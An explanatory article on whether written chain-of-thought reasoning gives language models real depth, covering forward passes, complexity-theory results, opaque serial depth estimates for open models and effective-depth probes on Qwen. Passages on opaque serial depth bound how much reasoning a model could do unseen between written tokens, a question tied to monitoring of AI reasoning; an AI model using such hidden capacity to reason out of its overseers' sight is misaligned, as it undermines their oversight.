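# Whether written reasoning gives language models real depth, and what more data, parameters and compute add

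## How a language model produces an answer, and what depth and scale mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a piece of text continues. GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek are families of such models. Almost all large language models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next fragment of a very large body of text. Further training makes it more useful to people. Since late 2024, that training has usually included a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Models trained this way write out intermediate working, sometimes pages of it, before they answer.

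Written reasoning helps language models, at least on mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about why, and about how far the benefit extends. Some take it as evidence that models now reason with real depth, while others attribute the gains to larger training runs or doubt that long reasoning stays coherent. "Depth" and "scale" each have several meanings in these arguments, which are easier to tell apart once we know how a model predicts a single word.

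### One forward pass

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and special characters. Each token in its vocabulary has its own list of numbers, the embedding. Gaperon, the model under study in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), uses 4,096 numbers per token and passes them through 32 layers. The list serves as a running state: each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), simplified a little:

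h(l) = h(l−1) + attention(l) + feed-forward(l)

where h(l) is the state after layer l. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, go through the two added terms matrix by matrix. Attention moves information between positions in the text. The state at the current position yields a "query", and the states at that position and all earlier ones yield "keys". The network multiplies query and key entry by entry and sums the products, and a function called softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one. The layer then mixes the content of the positions in those proportions and writes the mixture into the current state. It does this many times side by side, in separate attention heads. The feed-forward block stays within one position. One matrix compares the state with a large set of patterns, a simple non-linear function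 lets the strong matches through, and a second matrix adds whatever content goes with each match.

After the last layer, one more matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The scores come from the final position because each position attends only to itself and earlier ones, so no other position has access to the whole text. Choosing one token from the probabilities ends the forward pass.

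A model can carry out two dependent steps in a single run, the second using the result of the first. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model correctly finished with "Austin". Inside the network they found activity that represented Texas, on the path between Dallas and Austin. When they suppressed it and switched on the activity for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". A more direct shortcut also ran alongside these two steps. It is unclear how typical this is, because the team traced the steps through an approximate copy of the network and got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

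The parameters are the entries of all these matrices. Training sets them, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. A generic model might have 32 layers, a state of 4,096 numbers, and a feed-forward block four times as wide as the state. In each layer, attention has about 4 × 4,096² parameters and the feed-forward block about 8 × 4,096². That is roughly 200 million per layer and 6.4 billion in total, not counting the embeddings.

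### Writing a step means running the network again

To get a second token, the software appends the first one to the text and runs the same network, with the same parameters, on the longer input. A 500-token answer therefore takes 500 passes through the network. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes this process as many copies of one circuit, where each copy receives the prompt plus every token that the earlier copies produced.

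A chain of thought is intermediate text of this kind, which the model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. A model answering at once wrote 27. A model writing its steps first wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9. When it produced the 9, the 3 was already in its input, so the last pass only had to add 3 and 6.

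Writing the 3 down matters, even if the network might have worked it out internally, because every layer can then use it. Inside a transformer, information moves up through the layers and forward to later positions. Something that layer 25 computes at one position can reach layer 26 at the next position, but never layer 3. A written token gets around this limit because it goes back in at the bottom, as an embedding. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe chain of thought as the only way for a transformer to pass information from later layers to earlier ones.

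*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a token carries about 15 bits back to the bottom layer, compared with some 41,000 bits in the full internal state of a model with 2,560 numbers per position. Later passes receive more than those 15 bits, though, because they also use a cache of attention keys and values from earlier positions.

In 2022, Wei and colleagues tested whether extra passes alone help by prompting models to write a row of dots in place of the reasoning steps, with as many dots as the equation had characters. Accuracy was about the same as with no steps. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either. Nobody had trained these models to use dots, so training might still make a difference. But the results suggest that the models' answers depended on the content of the steps.

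### From scratchpads to reasoning models

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) observed that a network with a fixed number of layers does the same amount of computation on a hard sum as on an easy one if it has to answer in one pass. They trained models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad". For 29 + 57, the scratchpad has 9 + 7 giving 6, carry 1, and then 2 + 5 + 1 giving 8. The addition models had 2 million to 1 billion parameters and trained on sums of up to eight digits. Only models with a scratchpad learned the task, and only above a certain size. On polynomials, using a scratchpad raised the accuracy of a 137-billion-parameter model with four examples in its prompt from 8.8% to 20.1%. But when models had only 374 Python problems to train on, those that wrote out a program's states line by line got 5% right, compared with 10% for those that predicted its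 output directly.

Wei and colleagues then showed that a large enough model could write its own reasoning steps without special training, given eight worked examples in the prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy rose from 16% to 47%, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The benefit appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and were less accurate than when they answered directly.

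Surveys sometimes distinguish scratchpads from chains of thought. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scratchpad as a workspace whose stored values later steps reuse, and a chain of thought as only a list of values in order. The network treats both as earlier tokens that it can attend to, and "chain of thought" has become the usual name for either.

Up to this point, the steps came from a prompt or from training on worked traces. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model whose chain of thought had been trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME, a fifteen-question exam for strong American high-school students, its predecessor GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. These are OpenAI's own figures, but the gap is too wide for small differences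 in test conditions to explain. Pretraining had taught both models to continue text, and for o1 OpenAI added practice at producing chains of thought that end in right answers.

A reasoning model of this kind has learned, usually through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. *What is a reasoning model?*, an IBM explainer by Bergmann, traces the spread of these models after OpenAI's o1. Alibaba released QwQ in November 2024, Google released a reasoning model in December, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a detailed account of its training. Within weeks, IBM and Anthropic were shipping models with a setting for how much to write before answering. By mid-2025, Zhu and colleagues were calling written reasoning the norm. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that reasoning models are a rapidly growing part of the economy.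 OpenAI has since deprecated o1.

### Three questions about depth

When someone asserts or denies that reasoning models have "genuine depth", the claim may be about any of the following:

(a) Does the whole system, meaning the network plus the text it writes, carry out longer serial computations?

(b) Does each forward pass compute more deeply?

(c) Does accuracy hold as the number of dependent steps grows?

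Serial computation, in (a), is a sequence of operations that each need the result of the one before. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure it with an idea from complexity theory. They break the network down into elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, allow any number of these to happen at once, and count the longest chain that still has to run in order. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, one to add two pairs at once and one to add their sums. By this measure, one pass of Gemma 3 1B, a small open Google model, has a depth of at most 4,490, and one pass of Gemma 3 27B at most 11,662. If the larger model writes 1,000 tokens first, the chain can be up to about 11.7 million operations long. This is an upper limit, since a model can write 1,000 tokens without doing any useful serial computation.

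For (b), the relevant figure is the one for a single pass, and here the written steps change nothing. The longest serial computation between two points of readable text goes by the name of opaque serial depth. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different set of elementary operations and arrive at a rough formula for standard transformers:

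depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with L the number of layers, d the size of the running state and S the length of the text. The generic model above, on a text of 8,192 tokens, comes out at 32 × 78, or about 2,500. Doubling its layers doubles that. Doubling its width adds about 5%, even though the parameter count roughly quadruples. A model can therefore become enormously larger and hardly any deeper, which is more or less what happened: Sheffield and colleagues find that depth in openly released models has grown slowly, and that developers have added serial computation by having models write more. They quote Pachocki as putting the depth of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A factor of two still leaves room for a real change, and looped designs, which run some layers more than once per pass, could bring a much bigger one.

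The number of layers settles only part of (b), however. Some layers can contribute nothing, or only refine a prediction that earlier layers had already formed. Reinforcement learning adds no layers, but it could in principle make better use of the existing ones. Finding out whether it does requires experiments.

Question (c) is about reliability. Suppose each step is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and nothing corrects them. A chain of 100 steps then succeeds 37% of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps almost never does. Real chains can do better. Nye and colleagues argued that writing a result down as a definite token stops small internal errors from building up, and OpenAI says that o1 learned to recognise and correct its mistakes. Real chains can also do worse, because the model has to search a growing amount of text for earlier results. When Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong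 answers from a 137-billion-parameter model, they found that 46% of the chains were almost right but missed the answer because of a small error, such as a calculator slip or one missing step.

A system may do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a looped network could improve on (b) without writing anything, and a model that writes for an hour could do very well on (a) but still fail (c).

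### Five things that people call scale

"Scale" is no tidier. Developers can increase five separate inputs, and each does something different to the machine.

| Input | What more of it physically changes | Effect on the depth of one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The network works through more text while its parameters settle; its size stays the same | None |
| Parameters | The matrices get wider or the stack gets more layers, so each pass takes more arithmetic | Layers add depth, width adds very little |
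| Pretraining compute | More chips run for longer and perform more FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers | None by itself |
| Reinforcement-learning compute | The model makes more scored attempts at problems, and the scores shift the values of its parameters | No new layers, though existing ones may do different work |
| Inference compute | More forward passes go into one answer, while the parameters stay as they are | None |

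Pretraining compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a bigger run normally uses more parameters, data and compute, and comparing two generations of a model rarely isolates the effect of any one. Reinforcement learning scales separately. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that the limits on scaling it differ substantially from those on pretraining, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists the two as distinct bets. Every practice attempt in reinforcement learning consists of forward passes, so training a model to write longer chains of reasoning also increases the compute each attempt takes.

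Inference compute is the only one of the five that a developer can raise after training has finished. Bergmann divides it into longer outputs and more outputs. The AIME results for o1 show the effect of more outputs. o1 scored 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when graded on its most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000 attempts. The first two scores come from the same trained network, and only the number of runs changed. The third also depends on the scoring function, which OpenAI had to train as well.

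## Why writing steps adds computation, shown by tracking shuffled cups

Five cups stand in a row, with a ball under one of them. Someone swaps two cups at a time and, after n swaps, asks where the ball is. The player needs no special knowledge and only has to remember the ball's current position, a number from 1 to 5. But each position depends on the one before it, so the game is a clean test of question (a), whether written steps let a model carry out longer serial computations.

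Say there are eight swaps and the ball starts at position 2. Each swap is written as two positions, so "2–4" means that whichever cups are at positions 2 and 4 at that point trade places.

| Swap | 2–4 | 1–3 | 4–5 | 1–5 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 2–3 | 3–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball is now at | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

A model that writes its steps produces the bottom row, one number per forward pass. Each pass needs the ball's last position, which is the token the model just wrote, and the next swap, which attention can fetch from the prompt. The pass then looks up the ball's new position in a table of fifty entries (five positions times ten possible swaps), which a feed-forward block can easily hold. The eight-thousandth swap takes no more work than the first, so a network with very few layers can, in principle, follow a game of any length that fits in its context, if it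 writes down every position.

### Combining the swaps in pairs

A model that answers in one pass has to start on swap 5 before it has computed the ball's position after swap 4. It can do this by working out what swaps 5 and 6 together do to all five positions. A rearrangement can be written as five digits, where the first digit is where the cup from position 1 ends up, the second is where the cup from position 2 ends up, and so on. Swapping positions 2 and 4 is then 14325. The network combines all neighbouring pairs of rearrangements at once, then does the same with the results.

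| Stage | Rearrangements |
|---|---|
| Eight swaps | 14325, 32145, 12354, 52341, 21345, 12435, 13245, 12543 |
| After round 1 | 34125, 52314, 21435, 15243 |
| After round 2 | 31524, 51423 |
| After round 3 | 45312 |

In the first entry of round 1, the second digit is 4 because the first swap moves the cup at position 2 to position 4 and the second swap leaves it there. In the last row, the second digit is 5, so the ball that started at position 2 ends at position 5, as in the written solution.

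Three rounds replace eight steps. Doubling the number of swaps adds one round, so 1,000 swaps need 10 rounds, a million need 20, and n swaps need about log₂ n. The method does more work in total because it tracks five cups instead of one, but a transformer can do the extra work in parallel because it computes at all positions at once. In the first layer, each position could fetch the swap one place back and combine it with its own. In the second layer it could fetch the result two places back, and in the third layer, four places back. The method depends on the summary staying small, and the rearrangement for a million swaps is still five digits long.

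The cup game is a finite-state machine, a system with a fixed number of states whose next state depends only on the current one and the next input. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) cites a 2022 result by Liu and colleagues that transformers can follow any such machine with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. To extend this to other problems, the paper compares a transformer to a set of computers that each hold a small part of the data and exchange messages in rounds, and proves that R + 1 layers can imitate R rounds. For example, finding the connected pieces of a road network takes a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the longest distance within a piece.

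### Why a fixed number of layers should still run out

The pairwise method needs log₂ n rounds, and that number grows with n, but a trained network has a fixed number of layers. Past some length, the method no longer fits in the network. Handling every length would require a method whose number of rounds doesn't grow with n.

Such a trick exists for some games. If five cups sit on a round tray and each move turns the tray by some number of places, the order of the turns doesn't matter, so the network can add them all up at once and take the remainder after dividing by five. Attention can do this sum over the whole prompt in a single layer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that Liu's team extended the trick to every "solvable" group of operations, a mathematical family that includes the group of all rearrangements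 of four cups but not that of five.

To measure how hard a problem like tracking five cups is, theorists describe a parallel computation as a circuit of simple gates and count the rounds it takes. TC⁰ is the class of problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of rounds, whatever the input length n, with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of n. Its gates can be AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote, over any number of inputs. In NC¹, the gates take at most two inputs, and the number of rounds may grow like log n. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Complexity theorists widely believe that NC¹ also contains problems outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it.

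In 1986 David Barrington proved that composing rearrangements of five items is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so a fixed-round method for the cups would give one for every problem in that class. Allowing only swaps doesn't make the game easier in this sense, because any rearrangement of five cups takes at most four swaps. Following only one ball doesn't make it easier either, because five copies of the network could each follow a different cup and together recover the whole rearrangement.

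Li and colleagues turn this into a theorem about transformers. Write CoT[T, d, s] for the problems that some transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve using about T written steps, a state of about d numbers and about s bits for each number. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, then composing five-item rearrangements

- is in CoT[n, log n, 1]
- is not in CoT[0, poly(n), log n]

where poly(n) means some power of n. With about n written steps, a narrow state and a fixed precision are enough. With no written steps, the network fails even if its state gets far wider and its numbers more precise as the text gets longer.

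On real hardware, numbers don't get more precise as the text gets longer. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer with fixed precision and no written steps stays inside AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the majority gates. Mathematicians have proved that circuits of this kind can't tell whether a long string of ones and zeros has an even number of ones, so this limit doesn't depend on a conjecture. But the failure may only set in at enormous lengths. Li and colleagues' small networks learned to add numbers and take the remainder, which the theorem rules out for long enough sequences. They attribute this to the sequences being short enough for 16-bit numbers to be sufficiently precise.

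The same caution applies to the cups. A model with 32 layers that did one round of pairing in each could in principle follow 2³² swaps, over four billion, and 131,072 swaps need only 17 rounds. The theorem rules out a single network that works for every n, but it doesn't show that any real model has to write its steps to follow a hundred swaps. If real models do need to, the reason must lie in what they have learned.

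### A calculation with no known shortcut

The case for written steps is stronger on problems where pairing doesn't help. One example is squaring a number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed modulus, and repeating with the result. Starting from 3 with a modulus of 55, the results are 9, 26, 16, 36 and 31. After n rounds, the result is r^(2^n) mod N, where r is the starting number and N the modulus.

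Merging two squarings into a fourth power saves nothing, because the usual way to compute a fourth power is to square twice. The other option is to list, as with the cups, what a pair of squarings does to every possible starting number. That list has 55 entries for a modulus of 55, but no computer could store it for a modulus hundreds of digits long. Cryptographers conjecture that no method is essentially faster than doing the n squarings one after the other, even on a machine with a very large number of parallel processors. In 1996, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner used this idea to build "time-lock puzzles", which keep a message locked for roughly as long as the squarings take.

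The conjecture assumes that the modulus is the product of two large primes that the solver doesn't know. The small example doesn't meet these conditions, because its modulus is 55 = 5 × 11. Anyone who knows these factors can use the fact that adding (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40 to the exponent doesn't change the result. Dividing 2¹⁰⁰⁰ by 40 leaves a remainder of 16, so squaring 3 a thousand times gives the same result as 3¹⁶, which is 36 modulo 55.

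For that version, a logarithmic number of layers isn't enough either. If the conjecture holds, a network of a given depth can't solve the task once n is large, however wide it is, unless it feeds intermediate results back into its input.

### How much a given number of steps buys

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a fixed-depth transformer's computational power grows with the number of steps it writes.

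| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can solve | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| About log n | Little more than with no steps | CoT(log n) ⊆ L |
| About n | Every regular language, meaning every yes-or-no question that a finite-state machine can settle | REG ⊆ CoT(n) |
| Up to any power of n | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time | CoT(poly(n)) = P |

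The sign ⊆ means that every problem in the class on the left also belongs to the class on the right, and L is the class of problems that need only about log n cells of memory. The first two rows follow from a general result for t(n) written steps:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer with a head moving along a tape, can solve in about t steps. SPACE(s) is the set it can solve using about s cells of tape.

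For the left half, the transformer writes one token per step of the machine. Each token records only what changed: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which the head moved. To read a cell of the tape, a later pass attends to the most recent token that changed that cell. For the right half, simulating the transformer takes only enough memory to store the tokens it wrote, plus a small scratch area for recomputing each pass. The third bound is on time: an ordinary computer can run the simulation in roughly n² + t(n)² steps, because there are n + t(n) passes and each looks back over at most n + t(n) positions. If t(n) is a power of n, this total is polynomial. Together with the left half, this gives the "exactly" in the third row.

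A few written steps add little because a parallel machine can try every text the model might write. If a model writes ten tokens, each a yes or a no, there are 1,024 possible texts, and the machine can try them all at once and keep the one the model would have written. With log₂ n such tokens, where n is the input length, there are only n possible texts, so the machine can still try them all. Li and colleagues use this argument to show that logarithmically many steps don't lift a fixed-precision transformer out of AC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem for which logarithmically many steps help. With 1,000 tokens, the number of possible texts has 302 digits, which is too many to try.

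About n steps are enough to simulate a finite-state machine. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction writes the state after every input symbol and then one more token for the verdict, like the bottom row of the cup table with an extra entry at the end. Harder problems can be solved with more steps. For example, deciding whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets takes at most about n² steps, and possibly fewer. Polynomially many steps are enough for every problem in P, but Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large model that many times will usually cost too much.

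Li and colleagues prove a matching result with circuits:

SIZE[T(n)] ⊆ CoT[T(n), log n, 1]

SIZE[T(n)] contains the problems that circuits with about T(n) gates can solve. The transformer writes each gate's output as one token. Suppose a circuit takes two inputs, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, negates x₁, and then ANDs the result with x₂. The model first writes 1, the negation of x₁. In the next pass, attention fetches that 1 and x₂, the feed-forward block computes their AND, and the model writes 1. The position in the text determines which gate comes next and which values it needs.

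Each gate may depend on the one before it, so the gates must be computed one at a time. Writing T steps lets the model do about T serial steps of computation, while its layers alone allow only a fixed number. Li and colleagues suggest this explains the earlier finding that writing a row of dots helps no more than answering directly, since the dots don't record gate values.

A step in this theorem is only one logical operation on two bits, but each round of the hard version of the squaring problem needs far more text. A 600-digit number holds about 2,000 bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 262,144 entries, like that of Gemma 3 1B, carries at most 18 bits. Each intermediate result would therefore fill at least 110 tokens, not counting the working for the multiplication.

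Both groups also make idealised assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions assume attention that splits its weight exactly evenly among the positions it selects, a mask that stops each token from attending to itself, and a modified normalisation step. The limits they prove on what transformers can do hold without these changes. Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length, which differs from training one model for all lengths.

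### What training actually finds

The constructions above prove that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their results don't imply that a transformer can learn to use its steps well. The negative results apply to trained models, as far as their conjectures hold, because if no setting of the parameters solves a problem, training can't find one. Experiments are needed to show whether the positive results apply too.

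Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on four tasks: adding numbers and taking the remainder, combining rearrangements of five items, repeated squaring, and working out the output of a random circuit. They varied the number of layers and trained for a million steps, with 64 fresh examples per step. One group of networks learned to give only the answer, and another learned to write the partial results first. To check whether any advantage of the second group came only from the extra information it got during training, they added a third group. It also had to predict the partial results, but at positions in the original input, without getting its own earlier results back as input.

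On the five-item rearrangements, the networks that gave only the answer mostly stayed near 20%, the score expected from guessing among five positions. The third group did better than these but worse than the networks that wrote their steps, and the gap was largest for networks with few layers. On adding with a remainder, where a parallel shortcut exists, shallow networks in the third group also did well at moderate lengths. These results match the theory's prediction, and the third group's results make it hard to attribute the whole gain to extra training information.

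Li and colleagues designed the written steps themselves, so the experiment shows that networks can learn to follow a good procedure, but not whether they would find one on their own. Their squaring task used prime moduli below 1,000, which they acknowledge don't meet the conditions of the cryptographic conjecture. The theorem also can't explain chance-level scores at any particular length. If a network had enough layers for the pairwise method and still scored at chance, training must have failed to find that method.

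Training sometimes finds a method that needs fewer layers than steps. Sanford and colleagues used a task that chains lookups. Suppose a text contains "Bob Cleo", later "Ann Bob", and ends in "Ann". One lookup finds the earlier "Ann" and returns the word after it, "Bob". A second lookup starts from that "Bob", finds the earlier one, and returns "Cleo". They proved that a transformer of reasonable size needs about log k layers to do k lookups, and that this many are enough. The networks they trained showed the same threshold and had learned a method similar to the one in the proof.

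### The longest chain between two written tokens

The theorems concern growth and give no number for an actual model, whereas the depth measure from the previous section does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it, for a network that computes a function f, as

Depth(f) = the minimum, over all circuits that compute f, of the length of the longest path through the circuit

A circuit is not allowed to have vastly more gates than the network has parameters, because otherwise a giant table listing the answer to every possible input would make any function look shallow. The opaque serial depth is the largest depth between one readable point and the next, where readable points include the prompt and each written token.

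Their smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. A neuron multiplies each input by a parameter, adds up the products, and sets a negative sum to zero.

- In the first layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a parameter (1) and applies the zero rule (1). That makes 2.
- In the second layer, each neuron multiplies its four inputs at once (1), adds them in two rounds (2), and applies the zero rule (1). That makes 4.
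- The output multiplies four values (1) and adds them (2). That makes 3.

The total is 9. Widening each hidden layer from four neurons to 1,024 increases the rounds needed for each sum from two to ten, but raises the total only to 25. Keeping four neurons per layer and adding a third hidden layer raises the total from 9 to 13.

Doing the same for the Gemma 3 models, on a text of T tokens, gives these bounds:

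| Model | Layers | Depth of one pass, at most | At the longest text it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest and 2.6 times the depth. Text length hardly affects depth. In the 27B model, 52 layers use only a fixed window of the preceding text. The other ten use all of it, and each adds up T numbers twice, where T is the number of tokens, once to turn scores into weights and once to mix the content. Doubling the text adds one operation to each sum, or 20 across the ten layers. Going from 1,024 tokens to 128,000 therefore adds 140 operations, or about 1%.

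The previous section's figure of 11.7 million operations for 1,000 written tokens is for passes at the 27B model's maximum text length. With a 1,000-token prompt, the prompt and written tokens together stay under 2,048, so log₂ T rounds up to 11 and each pass has a depth of at most 11,322 + 220 = 11,542. The total path can be up to about 11.5 million operations, while the opaque serial depth is still 11,542.

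Only the picked token carries information from the end of one pass to the start of the next. If all 1,000 tokens were fixed in advance, as with the dots, a chain could go through the 62 layers only once, and its length would stay at 11,542 however many dots followed. One token can hold enough information for the cups, because a position from 1 to 5 takes less than three bits. A task with a large running state has to spread it over many tokens.

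All the Gemma figures are upper bounds, because finding the shallowest possible circuit is intractable and Brown-Cohen and colleagues measured one particular circuit. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation that published Sheffield and colleagues' formula, bounds the depth of Gemma 3 1B at 1,954, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 4,490. Redwood's rules let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so two 16-bit numbers can share one input and several small operations can merge into one gate. Depths can therefore be compared safely between models only under the same rules.

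The bounds are also a poor guide to how many useful steps fit in a pass, because most of the operations they count belong to long sums. In the cup game, one layer does one round of pairing, however many additions that takes, so the 62 layers are a better guide to the number of dependent steps than the 11,542 operations.

### Depth across open models

By Redwood Research's measure, no openly released model that writes a chain of thought has a depth above 17,000. Depth in open models has grown slowly, roughly in proportion to the number of active parameters (those used in a single pass) raised to the power 0.26, so ten times the active parameters brings about 1.8 times the depth. Redwood combines this with an older rule of thumb that active parameters should grow with the square root of training compute. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth rises by about 22% a year and doubles every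 three to four years.

Redwood Research gives no matching figure for the growth of written reasoning, but writing 1,000 tokens instead of answering immediately can lengthen the longest chain a thousandfold. At 22% growth a year, the same increase would take about 35 years. Looping the layers would change that trend, because it adds depth without any writing.

A model can have more parameters than another but less depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used an automatic calculator to find the depth of a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only some of the parameters. The design had 91 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active, and a calculated depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. Part of the gap arises because the design has 28 layers to Gemma's 48 and the calculation for it used a much shorter text.

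The measure can also count steps that add little reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, is unusually deep for its size by this measure. Each of its 61 layers runs two normalisation routines that repeat a small calculation, and each routine adds about 100 to the count, for a total of about 12,200. The routines work on 16 numbers at a time and have no trained parameters, so they can't hold much reasoning. Redwood Research regards the result as a flaw in its definition, and finds that the longest path is 25% shorter without the routines. Kimi K3, another open model, is harder to judge because its extra depth comes from a different kind of attention, which does process the text. Redwood Research thinks that some of this depth could support reasoning that never appears in writing.

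## Whether reasoning training makes each pass deeper, tested on Qwen models

Reasoning training doesn't change the opaque serial depth of a forward pass. The open part of question (b) is whether the training makes the model use layers that were idle. Researchers study this using effective depth, the number of layers that build new features rather than refine a prediction the network has already formed. A feature is any piece of information in the running state, such as the "Texas" that Lindsey and colleagues found between "Dallas" and "Austin".

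Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, concluded that the second half of a network mostly refines the model's prediction. They worked mainly with Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B and ten GSM8K problems.

### Looking inside a pass

One probe compares what a layer adds with the state it adds to. Both are lists of numbers, so we can compare their sizes and their directions. The usual measure of direction is cosine similarity:

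cos(u, h) = (u · h) / (|u| × |h|)

where u is the layer's output, h is the running state, u · h is the sum of their products entry by entry, and |u| and |h| are their lengths. Suppose the state is (3, 4). A layer that adds (4, −3) has a cosine of 0, because it writes something the state didn't contain. Adding (−1.5, −2) has a cosine of −1 and erases half of the state. Adding (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of +1 and strengthens what is already there.

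Around the middle of the network, the outputs of Llama's layers became much smaller relative to the state, and they grew again only in the last few layers. The cosine changed from negative to positive at the same point, so the layers went from erasing existing features to strengthening them. But if a layer strengthens an existing feature and writes a new one at the same time, this measure doesn't detect the new one.

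Another probe, the logit lens, takes the matrix that normally turns the final state into token scores and applies it to the state at a middle layer. This gives the prediction the network would make if it stopped there. Csordás and colleagues compared this prediction with the final one using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, and the number of top five tokens that matched. The early predictions began to approach the final one about halfway through the layers. The lens is only approximate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that it assumes a middle layer stores information in the format the output matrix expects, which may not be true.

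To test cause and effect, Csordás and colleagues ran a prompt normally, then again without one layer's contribution, and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. Skipping an early layer disturbed much of what followed. Skipping a late layer barely affected the other late layers, but it changed the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping an early layer did. Skipping layers in the second half of the network hardly affected later tokens. So the late layers do important work, but they seem to do it independently of one another, and later tokens make little use of it.

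They also trained linear maps to predict the states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, such as the middle layers of each network. The larger model seemed to spread similar work over more layers.

### Base and reasoning versions side by side

In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025), Hu, Zhou and Zhang applied these probes to Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models at four sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. At each size they compared a base model, a version with ordinary instruction training, and a reasoning version that DeepSeek had trained on text from its reasoning model R1, a method called distillation. The three versions have identical architectures, so any difference between them comes from training.

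The tests were HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday description, GSM8K, and the 2024 AIME. To turn the curves into numbers, Hu and colleagues set three rules for where the effective layers end:

- the layer where the average cosine turns from negative to positive
- the layer where the logit lens's KL divergence from the final prediction drops below half its maximum
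- the layer where the lens's top five tokens first overlap with the final top five by more than 30%

This table gives the layer for the base and reasoning versions by the cosine rule, and by the KL rule on GSM8K. Layers are numbered from zero, so layer 43 is the 44th of 64, or 69% of the way through.

| Model | Layers | Cosine, HellaSwag | Cosine, GSM8K | Cosine, AIME | KL, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
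| 1.5B base | 28 | 16 (61%) | 16 (61%) | 16 (61%) | 22 (82%) |
| 1.5B reasoning | 28 | 17 (64%) | 16 (61%) | 17 (64%) | 1 (7%) |
| 7B base | 28 | 16 (61%) | 11 (43%) | 16 (61%) | 23 (86%) |
| 7B reasoning | 28 | 16 (61%) | 16 (61%) | 16 (61%) | 24 (89%) |
| 14B base | 48 | 27 (58%) | 30 (65%) | 30 (65%) | 40 (85%) |
| 14B reasoning | 48 | 26 (56%) | 30 (65%) | 30 (65%) | 39 (83%) |
| 32B base | 64 | 43 (69%) | 46 (73%) | 46 (73%) | 57 (91%) |
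| 32B reasoning | 64 | 42 (67%) | 42 (67%) | 46 (73%) | 55 (88%) |

Hu and colleagues draw three conclusions:

- The share of layers that build features stays about constant as models grow.
- Reasoning training doesn't raise it.
- Harder problems don't raise it.

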